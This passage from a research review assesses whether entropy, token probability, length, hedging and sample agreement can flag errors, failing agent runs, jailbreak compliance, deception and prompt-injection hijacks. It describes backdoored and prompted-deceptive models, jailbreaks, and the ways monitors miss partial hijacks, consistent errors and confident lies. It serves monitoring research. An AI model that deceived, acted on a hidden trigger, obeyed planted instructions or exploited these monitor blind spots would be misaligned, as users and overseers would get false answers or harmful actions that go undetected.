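Under the first theorem, seeing the entropy helps a supervisor no more than seeing the text. The model has the same weights and receives the same question in both worlds, so every next-token distribution is the same. If the invented answer has an entropy of 0.3 nats in world B, the same answer has an entropy of 0.3 nats in world A, and the supervisor still can't tell which world it is. The theorem limits what the model can do, whatever the supervisor observes.

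Entropy can help when the model or its input differs between the worlds. If the study is real, it may have been in the training data, which would change the weights. If the model can look up documents, it may find the study in world A and nothing in world B. The missing-pages experiment by Moslonka and colleagues shows that entropy often changes with such a difference. But the text can change too, because a model with the document in its input can give details that a model without it would have to invent.

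Entropy's advantage over text-only methods is one of degree. A single answer is one draw from the model's distribution, while token probabilities describe the distribution at each step. Someone who sees only text can recover part of that information by repeating the question and checking whether the answers agree. Mason and Anand count this as a text-only method, yet in Gabriel and Wang's tests it did almost as well as first-token entropy. The case for entropy therefore rests on the experiments, its low compute requirements, and Mason and Anand's separate argument that training can't easily manipulate it.

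### When a confident answer token is a bad sign

After a long derivation that ends "so the answer is", the next token may be nearly certain whether or not the derivation is right. Althoubi found evidence that when a model reasons first, higher log-probability at this point can even predict a wrong answer. He fitted a linear model that predicts correctness from six signals: an activation probe, answer-token entropy, answer log-probability, length, agreement between samples and a count of hedging words. For Qwen3-8B, with the same model weights in both cases, the coefficient on log-probability was +0.129 with reasoning off and −0.176 with it on.

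Althoubi's explanation is that the reasoning trace commits the model to a conclusion before it writes the answer. On this account, log-probability measures how firm that commitment is, and a firm commitment is a bad sign on the problems the model gets wrong.

The coefficients describe log-probability's effect with the other five signals held constant, so they don't justify reversing a monitor that uses log-probability alone. A signal that predicts correctness by itself can get a negative coefficient beside a stronger signal that overlaps with it, and agreement had a much larger coefficient of +1.018 in the same fit. Althoubi also gives no error ranges. Qwen3-32B's coefficient was negative both with reasoning on (−0.379) and with it off (−0.080). Still, the coefficient was negative in all four reasoning models and positive in three of the four others, so the direction needs checking whenever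 an operator switches reasoning on.

Answer-token entropy was just as unstable. For Olmo-3-Think-32B, it had an AUROC of 0.389 on MATH-500 and 0.803 on AIME, although both are open-ended mathematics. Gabriel and Wang's results were probably better because the first answer token in a short factual reply often determines which name the model gives. In mathematics, the working has usually determined the answer by that point, so the useful uncertainty is earlier in the text.

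### Agreement between samples, and where it fails

Althoubi got much steadier results by computing entropy over eight sampled answers to the same problem. Averaged over the five benchmarks, this score's AUROC ranged from 0.828 to 0.879 across models, compared with 0.453 to 0.621 for answer-token entropy. Sampling whole answers repeats the reasoning, so it can reveal when different derivations lead to different conclusions.

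Agreement fails when a model makes the same mistake every time. In *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025), Tan, Sun and colleagues call this a *self-consistent error*: the model's most likely answer is wrong, and 15 further samples all mean the same thing. They compared detectors on these errors and on *inconsistent errors*, where at least one sample differed. The AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, a set of science questions, were:

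| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.882 | 0.461 |
| Token probability | 0.819 | 0.633 |

Semantic entropy's sharp drop in performance on self-consistent errors follows almost from the definition, since it measures disagreement between samples and these errors were selected for agreement. The drop for token probability is more informative. Across four models and two datasets, it scored 0.648 to 0.861 on inconsistent errors but only 0.457 to 0.633 on self-consistent ones. Switching from repeated sampling to token probabilities therefore does little to detect the errors that agreement checks miss. Activation probes also did worse on self-consistent errors, but they lost less of their predictive power.

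The problem doesn't seem to go away in larger models. Across nine Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, inconsistent errors became much rarer as model size increased, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. The errors that remain in a larger model are therefore harder for these methods to catch.

Reasoning has a similar effect. Althoubi measured the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem are identical. If $n_a$ of the $n$ wrong answers give the value $a$, that chance is

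$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

If three of four wrong answers are "12" and the other is "15", $C$ is 0.5. Turning reasoning on raised the average $C$ from 0.379 to 0.509 for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, and the average rose in all ten combinations of model size and benchmark. Reasoning also made errors less common, so agreement remained a strong signal. For the same model and benchmark, its AUROC was 0.918 with reasoning and 0.952 without.

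When a model repeats a mistake across samples, a different model is more likely to expose it than another sample from the same model. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

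## Can surface statistics show that an agent's run is failing?

A coding agent's failed runs are longer on average than its successful ones, but much of the difference comes from hard tasks taking more steps. Surface statistics can therefore help an operator identify tasks the agent will probably fail. But early in a run, they are almost useless for predicting whether one attempt will go worse than another at the same task.

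An agent is a language model that works in a loop. The model writes an action, such as a command to open a file, edit code or run tests. A program called a framework then carries out the action and adds the result to the model's input. Each pass through the loop is a *step*, and the whole sequence is a *run*. Most of the evidence comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues from open-source Python projects. A run succeeds if the agent's final code passes the tests for that issue.

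An agent's run takes far more time and computing power than a single answer. Pham, Shamsabadi and colleagues (*AgentStop*, 2026) ran a coding agent on a laptop, where failed runs averaged nine minutes and used twice as much energy as successful ones. An operator can also stop the run, restart it or call a person between any two steps. A warning is most useful early, before the run has used up its budget.

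### Failed runs are longer and more variable

Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour*, compared the runs of three coding agents on SWE-bench Verified and on SWE-bench Lite, another selection from the same benchmark. They counted each thought, action and result as a separate step. The average number of steps, with the standard deviation in brackets, was:

| Agent and benchmark | Successful runs | Failed runs | Difference |
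|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, Lite | 61 (47) | 80 (61) | +31.0% |
| OpenHands, Verified | 54 (40) | 99 (81) | +82.5% |
| SWE-agent, Lite | 158 (55) | 178 (58) | +12.6% |
| SWE-agent, Verified | 152 (56) | 180 (59) | +18.5% |
| Prometheus, Lite | 87 (35) | 136 (101) | +56.6% |
| Prometheus, Verified | 147 (74) | 221 (134) | +50.7% |

Failed runs were longer in every row, and their lengths varied more. Some ended fairly quickly, while others lasted hundreds of steps. Majgaonkar and colleagues suggest that stopping runs early could reduce the waste.

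Successful and failed runs overlap a lot in length. For SWE-agent on Verified, the gap of 28 steps between the averages is only half the standard deviation of either group. If the lengths in both groups followed a bell curve, length would have an AUROC of about 0.64. A step limit that suits SWE-agent would also be far too high for OpenHands, whose failed runs were shorter on average than SWE-agent's successful ones.

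### On the same task, the longer runs succeed

*Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) repeated the comparison on 9,374 runs by 19 agents. Nearly all the agents had attempted all 500 Verified tasks. For every agent, failed runs were longer than successful ones, by 14.0% to 111.9%.

The relationship reversed in a comparison of different agents on the same task, using the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others didn't. Agents that solved a task took 44.0 steps on average, compared with 39.6 for agents that failed it. The successful runs were longer on 263 of the 416 tasks.

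An invented example shows how both facts can be true. Two agents each attempt an easy task ten times and a hard task ten times. Each agent always takes the same number of steps on a given task, whether or not it succeeds.

| | Easy task | Hard task | Average steps when the agent succeeds | Average steps when it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful agent | 30 steps, solves 9 of 10 | 60 steps, solves 5 of 10 | 40.7 | 55.0 |
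| Hasty agent | 20 steps, solves 6 of 10 | 50 steps, solves 1 of 10 | 24.3 | 40.8 |
| Average steps, successful runs | 26.0 | 58.3 | | |
| Average steps, failed runs | 22.0 | 53.6 | | |

Each agent's failed runs (across a row) are longer than its successful ones, because most of its failures are on the hard task, which takes more steps. But on any one task (down a column), successful runs are longer, because the careful agent takes more steps and succeeds more often.

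The real agents fit this pattern. All 19 took more steps on harder tasks, and agents that devoted a larger share of their steps to testing tended to solve more. Agents that edited code heavily in their first ten steps solved fewer tasks, and Mehtiyev and Assunção propose a monitor that flags such editing. But in six agents they examined closely, these habits hardly changed with the size of the fix a task needed. Early editing may therefore be a better sign of a weak agent than of a bad run by a given agent.

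Their data can't settle what happens when one agent repeats one task, because each agent attempted each task only once.

### Hard tasks and failing attempts

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) uses repeated attempts to hold both the agent and the task fixed. In one example, an agent attempted two Django tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that ignored the runs and gave every attempt its task's failure rate, 0.1 or 0.9, would have an AUROC of 0.900 over all 20 runs but exactly 0.5 within either task.

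The usual practice is to pool runs from many tasks and compute one AUROC. That figure is a weighted average:

$$A_{\text{pooled}} = w\,A_{\text{within}} + (1-w)\,A_{\text{cross}}$$

Here $A_{\text{within}}$ compares failed and successful runs by the same agent on the same task, $A_{\text{cross}}$ compares all other pairs of failed and successful runs, and $w$ is the share of pairs that match on both agent and task. In the collections that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied, $w$ was at most 0.00068. If a monitor improved from guessing to perfect ranking on these matched pairs and nothing else changed, its pooled AUROC would rise by only 0.0003. The published pooled scores of 0.85 to 0.94 are therefore weak evidence that a monitor can recognise a failing run.

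Length did little better than chance on the stricter test. On SWE-bench tasks that an agent had attempted ten times each, a predictor based on the tokens and turns used so far had a within-task AUROC of 0.502 to 0.503 during the first ten turns.

Prediction was better later in the run and for weaker agents. For agents built on three Llama-3 models, the score of a predictor that used counts and text from the run rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten. Across 17 models in another collection, the within-task score fell with model capability, from 0.832 for the weakest to 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. The models differ in other ways too, but the trend suggests that this kind of monitoring may work poorly on frontier agents.

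### What a predictor sees at 20,000 tokens

*Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested early prediction on 147,002 recorded runs from four combinations of model and framework. The main checkpoint was at 20,000 tokens, when nearly all runs were still going. The predictor used eight features of the issue's description, such as its length and whether it mentioned an error. It also used as many as 18 counts from the run so far, including files opened, commands repeated, error messages, edits and tests.

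By then, 87.5% of active runs in the largest collection, which used Qwen3-Coder in the OpenHands framework, had run a test, and 32.8% had edited code. Adding the counts to the issue description raised the pooled AUROC from 0.57 to 0.61. Within tasks, the AUROC was between 0.49 and 0.50 in all four settings.

Srinivasan and colleagues also trained a small language model to read the recent text of each run, in case the counts were too crude. It too scored 0.50 within tasks. Checking after each run how much of the reference fix the agent's edits overlapped still gave only 0.62, and a live monitor doesn't have the reference fix.

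In the largest collection, the counts improved slowly as the runs went on:

| Tokens so far | Runs still active | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 93% | 0.52 |
| 40,000 | 69% | 0.54 |
| 60,000 | 23% | 0.56 |

By 60,000 tokens, stopping a run saves less, and most runs have already finished.

### The final length is unknown while the run is going

Studies of finished runs can use each run's total step count, which a live monitor doesn't have. At step 30, the operator knows only that the run will last at least 30 steps. If a monitor checks every run at step 30, they all have the same step count, so the monitor can't use it to rank them.

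Final length can also leak into a predictor that seems to use only the early part of a run. Some researchers place the checkpoint at a fixed fraction of the finished run, such as 25%. A 40-step run then reaches its checkpoint at step 10 and a 120-step run at step 30. If the predictor sees $k$ steps, the final length is

$$T = \frac{k}{0.25} = 4k$$

The predictor doesn't need to do this calculation explicitly, because any feature that grows with the number of steps will carry the information.

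Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues measured the effect by rebuilding a published predictor called Automata. It scored 0.630 with a checkpoint at 25% of the finished run, but 0.566 with a checkpoint at a fixed turn that covered about as much of the run. Final length alone scored 0.614, which means that much of the apparent early warning came from information about when the run would end. A fair test sets checkpoints at a fixed number of steps or tokens.

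### Does stopping or restarting save anything?

Srinivasan and colleagues used the recorded runs to simulate restarts. At 20,000 tokens, a rule stopped the half of active runs with the lowest predicted chance of success and replaced each with another recorded attempt at the same task. Both attempts shared a limit of 75,000 tokens, so the replacement had 55,000 left. The percentages of runs that ended in success were:

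| Framework and model | Never stop | Restart low-scoring runs | Restart the same number at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, Qwen3-Coder | 46.15 | 41.53 | 41.99 |
| SWE-agent, Qwen3.5 | 28.71 | 20.66 | 18.68 |
| OpenHands, Qwen3.5 | 27.19 | 20.16 | 19.39 |
| OpenHands, MiniMax-M2.5 | 41.05 | 35.76 | 36.42 |

Leaving the runs alone was best in every row. It solved at least as many tasks as restarting, and used no more tokens, in 223 of 224 combinations of setting, token limit, threshold and stopping rule. Seven of those 223 were ties, and in the remaining combination restarting gained less than 0.01 percentage points. Restarting does worse because the new attempt has to explore the code again with fewer tokens left.

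In both Qwen3.5 settings, the predictor beat random restarts even though it couldn't rank attempts at the same task. Srinivasan and colleagues found that almost all of this gain came from stopping more runs on hard tasks, where few would have succeeded anyway.

Stopping runs that seem likely to fail, without replacing them, can save tokens, but it also stops some runs that would have succeeded. Wang, Lyu and colleagues tested three monitors on Qwen3.6-27B in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026), each set to stop about 5% of the runs that would have succeeded. A rule based only on step count saved 11.4% of all tokens. A version of Pham and colleagues' AgentStop, which uses token log-probabilities, token counts and repetition between steps, saved 12.5%. A small language model trained to read the issue and the latest steps saved 20.4%.

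The step-count rule stopped 9.8% of runs. About two-thirds of those would have failed, but they made up only a fifth of all failures. Per 100 runs, the rule lost roughly three successes and saved 11.4% of the tokens, so the tokens used per solved task fell by about 7%.

In Pham and colleagues' tests on SWE-bench Verified, AgentStop had an AUROC of 0.6 to 0.7 in the first ten steps. Using it to stop runs at step 5 cut the energy wasted on failures by 18% to 19% and lost fewer than 5% of the successes. On web research questions, AgentStop was no better than guessing for a model with 1.7 billion parameters. A simple step limit would also have been useful on the coding tasks, since no run that went past step 60 succeeded.

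These savings are consistent with the near-chance scores within tasks, because both studies pooled different tasks, and abandoning a hopeless task saves tokens even if the monitor has detected only that the task is hard. Srinivasan and colleagues object that an operator could screen out hard tasks before the run, without using 20,000 tokens first. But in their largest collection, the early counts slightly improved the pooled ranking, so screening in advance would be a little less accurate.

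Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that information about difficulty is more useful for choosing which tasks to attempt than for stopping bad runs. With two million tokens for 500 tasks, a policy that favoured easy tasks requiring few tokens solved 162, compared with 53 for one that took tasks in turn. The policy used success rates from another model and average token use from past runs, which an operator would have to estimate for new tasks. Adding a monitor that stopped bad runs helped only once its within-task AUROC reached 0.84 to 0.93, depending on the budget. The early monitors they tested scored 0.50 to 0.55.

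Restarting seems to work better when the new attempt can reuse the old one's work. When Wang and colleagues' monitor was set to stop about 25% of the runs that would have succeeded, restarting from scratch raised the share of solved tasks only from 66.6% to 66.8%, even with a fresh budget. Offering the new attempt the old one's code edits raised the share to 71.8%. This used 43.8% more tokens than single runs without a monitor.

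### When is a failure decided?

A run may be lost well before anything visible goes wrong. To find where this happens, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, restarted failed runs from intermediate points and let the agent continue many times from each. The share of continuations that succeed estimates the *prefix value*, the agent's chance of success from that point with its remaining steps. The study covered 47 failed runs by Qwen3.6-27B, on tasks that the agent solved in two to six of eight attempts.

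The largest drop in prefix value came a median of 28% of the way through the run. In 35 of the 47 runs, it came at or before the agent's first edit. A median of six steps later, the run reached the point of no return, after which the chance of success stayed below 15% with high statistical confidence. A second, weaker model gave nearly the same timing, with the largest drop at 27%.

The step where the chance of success fell most usually looked ordinary. In one run on the plotting library Matplotlib, 9 of 32 continuations from step 5 succeeded. At step 6 the agent ran a harmless file search because it had settled on the wrong part of the code, and none of 32 continuations from there succeeded. A count of commands or errors would have shown only one more search. In 30 of the 47 runs, the chance of success fell gradually over many steps instead of collapsing at one.

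Seven of the 47 failed runs had no explicit error signal (an error report, a failing test or a command that ended in an error) after the first edit, so a monitor that waits for such signals would have missed them. It would have been too late in 24 of the other 40, where the first signal came after the point of no return.

Shen and colleagues estimate that restarting failing runs at the best measured point would raise the success rate on these tasks from 44% to 57%, assuming the controller left successful runs alone. Restarting every run at step 10 would lower the rate to 37%. Of 240 real restarts they carried out at the measured points, 39% succeeded, compared with an estimated 26% if the agent had continued. But locating those points took an average of 331 extra continuations per run, far too many for a live monitor.

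## Do surface features detect unsafe or deceptive behaviour?

Surface features can detect unsafe behaviour when it changes the form of the output, such as when a model that normally refuses a request answers it at length. They do much worse when a harmful answer or action looks like ordinary work. Several of the strongest results come from tests where researchers told a model to mislead or scripted the attack, so the signal may partly reflect the instructions.

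Misconduct, such as writing a phishing email, is harder to detect than a mistake because the model need not be uncertain about how to do it. Deception adds another difficulty because, unlike an honest mistake, it works better when the output sounds normal.

### Does entropy detect danger or refusal?

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. A *jailbreak* is a prompt designed to get a harmful answer anyway. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Instincts*, made 1,000 jailbreak attempts on four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and compared the mean token entropy of the refusals with that of the harmful answers:

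| Model | Refusals | Harmful answers | Difference | AUROC of the best single threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.477 | 1.161 | 0.684 | 0.78 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.668 | 1.158 | 0.490 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.911 | 1.413 | 0.502 | 0.76 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.651 | 1.016 | 0.365 | 0.74 |

The last column is calculated from the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic that the researchers report for each model, which is the largest gap at any one threshold between the share of harmful answers flagged and the share of refusals flagged. For Llama-3.1-8B the gap is 0.569, so a yes-or-no flag at that threshold has an AUROC of 0.5 + 0.569/2, or 0.78. There is a real difference between the two groups, but they overlap a good deal.

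Shen and colleagues explain the difference by the way models learn to refuse. Safety training makes a model practise refusals until it has a small set $\mathcal{R}$ of templates. Its probability of giving response $o$ to a harmful request $q_h$ is then roughly a mixture of them:

$$P(o \mid q_h) \approx \sum_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \alpha_r\, P(o \mid r)$$

Here $\alpha_r$ is the weight of template $r$. Each template fixes most of its words, so the entropy is low. A jailbreak pushes the model away from the templates and into less familiar text. Shen and colleagues conclude that models "know" when they should refuse, and that entropy reveals this.

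Their explanation also supports a simpler reading, that low entropy indicates stock wording and has little to do with danger. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) collected two chat models' responses to 1,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful instructions. The most common five-word opening appeared in about 1% of responses to harmless instructions but more than 20% of responses to harmful ones. Half of Llama-3-8B's responses to harmful instructions began with "I cannot provide information".

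Zhang and colleagues then trained a model to answer harmful instructions with either a fixed refusal or a fixed sentence unrelated to safety. It learned both almost perfectly within about 100 training steps. A model can therefore learn a predictable refusal much as it learns any other fixed string.

The distinction matters because most ordinary outputs are neither refusals nor harmful answers. A travel plan or a short story doesn't follow a refusal template either, and its entropy may be as high as that of a harmful answer. Shen and colleagues compared only responses to jailbreak attempts, so their figures don't give a false positive rate for ordinary traffic. A monitor with a threshold between the two averages in the table might flag a large share of normal answers. An operator who only needs to detect refusals could search for "I can't" instead.

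A training experiment in *Safety Instincts* also supports this. The researchers rewarded the four models for low-entropy responses to 15,000 unlabelled prompts. Averaged over 20 jailbreak methods, the models resisted 82.8% to 95.6% of attacks before training and 98.7% to 100% after it. With enough training, however, they occasionally refused harmless questions too, as one would expect if low entropy goes with refusing, whether or not the request is dangerous.

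The entropy gap also depends on how developers word refusals. Zhang and colleagues propose training models to explain why each request is harmful instead of repeating a stock apology. These refusals vary more, so their entropy would probably be higher, and the gap could shrink even if the model were just as safe.

Sensitive subjects also cause false alarms. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) used an internal signal, entropy from a model's intermediate layers, to separate harmful prompts from safe ones. The separation was clear when the safe prompts were everyday requests, but weaker when they were harmless prompts on sensitive themes, such as drug use in a story. A test that uses only everyday requests as its safe examples can therefore make a monitor look better than it is.

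### Length separates refusals from answers

The evidence on length is ambiguous in the same way. *The Cost of Thinking* (2025) found that reasoning traces were longer before harmful answers than before safe ones in all three groups of models it tested. But if a model stops reasoning soon after it decides to refuse, its refusals will have short traces, and length will again distinguish refusing from answering. Searching for refusal phrases can't fully replace measuring length, because some of the harmful answers contained phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I can't".

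Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Side Effects of Being Smart*, provide a comparison with few refusals in it. They tested models that accept images on requests whose harmful purpose becomes clear only when the model combines several pictures. For four of the models, they also compared the lengths of safe and unsafe answers, leaving out any answer under 1,000 characters. The average lengths in tokens were:

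| Model | One image: safe | One image: unsafe | Several images: safe | Several images: unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 492 | 475 | 811 | 639 |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 394 | 427 | 478 | 438 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 1,768 | 1,887 | 2,480 | 2,487 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking | 707 | 829 | 1,396 | 1,376 |

Unsafe answers were longer in four of the eight comparisons and shorter in the other four. Most of the differences were small.

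Chen and colleagues had another model sort the safe outputs from the multi-image tests, and fewer than 5% were refusals for each of these four models. Most of the rest were evasions, such as general scientific background that didn't help with the harmful task. When safe and unsafe outputs are both long, average length hardly distinguishes them. A monitor based on length could therefore miss a model that complies where another would give a long, harmless answer.

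### Screening the prompt instead

Operators can also apply these statistics to the incoming prompt. In 2023, Alon and Kamfonas proposed flagging prompts with high perplexity. Early automated jailbreaks added near-gibberish strings, which have high perplexity because a language model gives them a very low probability. Newer attacks search for fluent wording, which a simple perplexity threshold is likely to miss.

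*Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) tracks entropy token by token. It takes a baseline from the system prompt and raises an alarm when the user's message departs from that baseline for a sustained stretch. Plain perplexity filters are still a reasonable check for crude attacks, but not a general defence. Prompt filters don't show whether an attack succeeded, because that depends on the model's output.

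### Hedging in medical advice

In medical advice, caution can be part of safe behaviour. *Cross-Platform Evaluation of Large Language Model Safety in Pediatric Consultations* (Zolfaghari, 2026) tested two Llama models and one Mistral model on 300 questions about children's health. Across 876 responses, the number of hedging phrases had a correlation of 0.68 with a safety score. Zolfaghari calls hedging a robust signal of safety that doesn't depend on the model.

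However, hedging is part of the score. A program awarded up to 15 points by searching each response for keywords:

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| No definite diagnosis | 3 |
| Advice to see a professional | 5 |
| Hedging phrases | 1 each, up to 3 |
| Recognition of an emergency | 2 |
| No drug doses or treatment instructions | 2 |

The phrase "should consult" can add six points, one because it is a listed hedging phrase and five because the word "consult" counts as advising a professional.

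The scoring rules explain most of the reported effect. According to Zolfaghari, no response recognised an emergency, so a response with no hedges could earn at most 10 points, which was the median for each model. Adding two hedges to a 10-point response raises its score to 12. Responses with two or more hedges averaged 12.1 points, compared with 9.8 for the others. The points awarded for hedging therefore account for about two of the 2.3 points between the groups.

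Zolfaghari also reports that every response with at least two hedges recommended seeing a professional and none gave an inappropriate diagnosis. But there must have been very few such responses. Mistral hedged in 22% of its responses and averaged 0.22 hedges per response, so almost every response that hedged did so only once. The Llama models hedged even less.

Hedging looks less reassuring when the models are compared. A model can add a disclaimer and still tell a parent what illness the child has. Mistral hedged most, but it gave inappropriate diagnoses in 13.0% of its responses, compared with 7.7% and 6.0% for the Llama models.

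The prompt had also told all three models to use hedging language. A missing hedge may therefore show that a model ignored its instructions, which is useful to know but doesn't establish a general link between hedging and safety. Hedging also counts in favour of a response here, whereas in tests of factual accuracy it was more common in wrong answers. An operator therefore can't use one hedging score to detect both errors and unsafe advice.

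### Can style give away a deceptive model?

For decades, psychologists have looked for verbal signs that people are lying. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026) scores texts on 26 features from four theories of human deception. One theory predicts that liars use fewer first-person pronouns because lying makes them uncomfortable. Another predicts simpler language because lying takes mental effort, and a third predicts fewer sensory details because the liar didn't experience the event.

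These explanations don't transfer easily to language models. A model's account of a holiday doesn't come from experience even when it is true, and generating each token takes the same computation whether the sentence is true or false. Researchers therefore have to test directly whether deceptive models have a recognisable style.

Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues (2026), in *RogueAI*, tested this with a game at an Italian science festival. Visitors questioned two agents about a fictional crime. Both agents ran on GPT-4.1, but one was told to always tell the truth and the other was allowed to lie. Players could ask each agent up to four questions before choosing which one to shut down. They chose the agent that was allowed to lie in 235 of 415 games, or 56.6%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

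The deceptive agent wrote slightly less, hedged more and often answered with a question:

| Average per reply | Truthful agent | Deceptive agent |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 75.1 | 70.7 |
| Replies with a hedge | 16.6% | 29.8% |
| Question marks | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| Ellipses | 0.004 | 0.024 |

A logistic regression on these four markers identified the deceiver in 75.6% of games. Even the rule "choose the agent that used fewer words" was right 60.8% of the time. Players mostly focused on what the agents said. In the 37.1% of games where they accused an agent directly, they were right 50.6% of the time, compared with 60.2% in the other games.

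This shows that a model instructed to mislead can leave a trace in its style that most people miss. But the researchers' prompts may have created part of that trace. In all three scenarios, the deceptive agent was instructed to divert the conversation if the detective asked about the crime. Replying with a question is an obvious way to do that, and question marks were the strongest marker. The researchers also trained and tested the regression on different games from the same three scenarios, so it might be less accurate on a new scenario.

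The game is also easier than monitoring a deployed model. The classifier had to pick which one of two agents was deceptive and could compare them on the same case. An operator usually has one model and no honest copy to compare it with. A monitor that flagged every reply containing a hedge would have an AUROC of only 0.57, based on the rates in the table.

### Confidence when a model deceives

Token probabilities might reveal a lie that isn't apparent from the wording. *Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) tested this on scenarios from two benchmarks, DeceptionBench and MASK, in which the model had a motive to mislead but no instruction to do so. Another model read each reasoning trace and answer, along with the correct answer, and judged whether the response was deceptive. This judge flagged 47% of Qwen3-32B's responses on DeceptionBench and 27% on MASK when the prompt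 simply asked for an answer.

The researchers averaged the probabilities of all the tokens in a response, then compared this average with two numbers that they asked the model to report. *Belief* was how likely the answer was to be true, and *commitment* was how firmly the model could defend it. Low belief was the best signal of deception for Qwen3-32B and GLM-4.7-Flash:

| Score | Qwen, DeceptionBench | Qwen, MASK | GLM, DeceptionBench | GLM, MASK |
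|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low stated belief | 0.884 | 0.864 | 0.716 | 0.825 |

Token probability did worse than stated belief for both models. It did better for GPT-OSS-20B on DeceptionBench, but that result is based on only 33 deceptive responses.

Asking the right question therefore worked better than a passive statistic, although it requires changing the prompt. The wording matters. Qwen's stated commitment scored only 0.732 and 0.723 on the two benchmarks, because a model can report that it could defend an answer it rates as probably false.

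Instructions can also make deceptive answers more assertive. In a separate test, Asad and colleagues asked Qwen for false answers to ethical dilemmas. Telling it to express maximum certainty raised its average commitment from 0.438 to 0.850, while its stated belief stayed below 0.08. In another comparison, readers were more likely to follow the deceptive answer with the higher commitment 78% of the time. A monitor that treats an assertive tone as a sign of safety could therefore pass the most persuasive lies.

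All of these signals failed on a version of Qwen2.5-72B with a *backdoor*, a behaviour that training ties to a hidden trigger. The model answered yes-or-no questions correctly unless the user's message contained a female name, when it gave the wrong answer. On average, it rated those wrong answers as 87% likely to be true. Belief, commitment and token probability all had AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.56.

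Asad and colleagues suggest that training had changed what the model treated as true, so it wasn't lying. Either way, an operator gets false answers on cue, with no change in the model's confidence. Some other backdoored models also reported high belief in their false answers.

Lie detectors that use log-probabilities have a similar weakness. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) tested one that asks the model 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions after a suspect answer, then uses a classifier to look for a pattern in the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no". Asad and colleagues report that such detectors did substantially worse on models that training had made deceptive than on models prompted to lie. Good results on prompted lies are therefore weak evidence about a model that deceives for other reasons. This is why researchers have also developed activation probes for deception and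 sabotage, as in *Telling FIBS* (2026).

### Agents that follow an attacker's instructions

An agent can also become unsafe because of something it reads. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker plants instructions in an email, web page or file, and the agent may follow them as if they came from the user. *AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) presents 12,536 synthetic agent runs for testing detectors of such hijacks, covering email, banking, web browsing, coding and medical records.

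Their simplest detector is a logistic regression on six features:

- the number of steps in the run
- the number of messages or transfers to recipients outside the user's known contacts and their organisations
- whether there was any such recipient
- whether there was any link to an outside website
- the number of actions with names such as "send", "delete" or "transfer"
- the number of suspicious terms, such as "security notice", in the agent's reasoning and the material it read

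The detector had an AUROC of 0.734, but its success depended heavily on the kind of run:

| Kind of run | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Full hijack: the agent serves the attacker from the injection onwards | 88.0% |
| Delayed hijack: one harmful step among normal ones | 23.1% |
| Partial hijack: one or two harmful steps, then recovery | 8.2% |
| Injection that the agent resisted | 18.7% |
| Harmless run with suspicious-looking content | 11.6% |
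| Ordinary run | 10.5% |

The detector flagged partial hijacks slightly less often than ordinary runs, so at this threshold it provided no useful warning of them. A single bad step can send a password or move money, but it changes a total over the whole run very little.

The high score for full hijacks may also be specific to this dataset. Outside recipients were the most important feature, and the model that generated the runs often wrote attacks that asked for data to be sent to an outside address. The same invented domain appeared in 28.9% of the injected texts. Other attacks need no outside recipient. In the medical runs, for example, hijacked steps often altered a patient's record. About one attacked run in five had no outside recipient, outside link or suspicious term.

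Suspicious terms were especially misleading. They appeared in 71.0% of the attacked runs, but in 94.7% of the runs where the agent resisted the injection and 97.3% of the harmless runs designed to look suspicious. A language model that reviewed the data also rejected 1,494 of the 1,500 suspicious-looking harmless runs, often wrongly identifying attacks in them. Replacing a keyword count with a second model therefore doesn't guarantee better accuracy.

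Real attacks would also be much rarer than in the test, where 44% of the runs were attacks. Suppose 100 of 10,000 runs are attacks, with the same mix of types as in the test, and the rest are ordinary. The detector would catch about 55 attacks and raise about 1,040 false alarms, so only one alarm in 20 would be correct.

### Which behaviours leave a trace?

Surface features detect unsafe behaviour most easily when it requires output the system doesn't normally produce. For example, a long answer to a request that the model usually refuses is a warning sign, and an email to a stranger is easy to spot if the agent has only ever written to colleagues. In such cases, an exact rule, such as requiring approval for new recipients, is likely to be more useful than a general risk score.

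Unsafe behaviour leaves little or no surface trace when the harmful output has the same form as a normal one. A false "yes" looks like a true one, and a wrong entry in a medical record looks like a routine update. Detecting these requires checking the content against the facts, the user's request or the agent's permissions.

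## Do the signals survive a change of task, format or model?

A surface feature often still helps rank outputs by risk after a change of task or model, but its old threshold rarely works, and some features reverse direction. Changing the task seems to matter more than changing the model. Length, one of the best signals on open-ended mathematics, was the least portable in Althoubi's tests.

### Three ways a monitor can break

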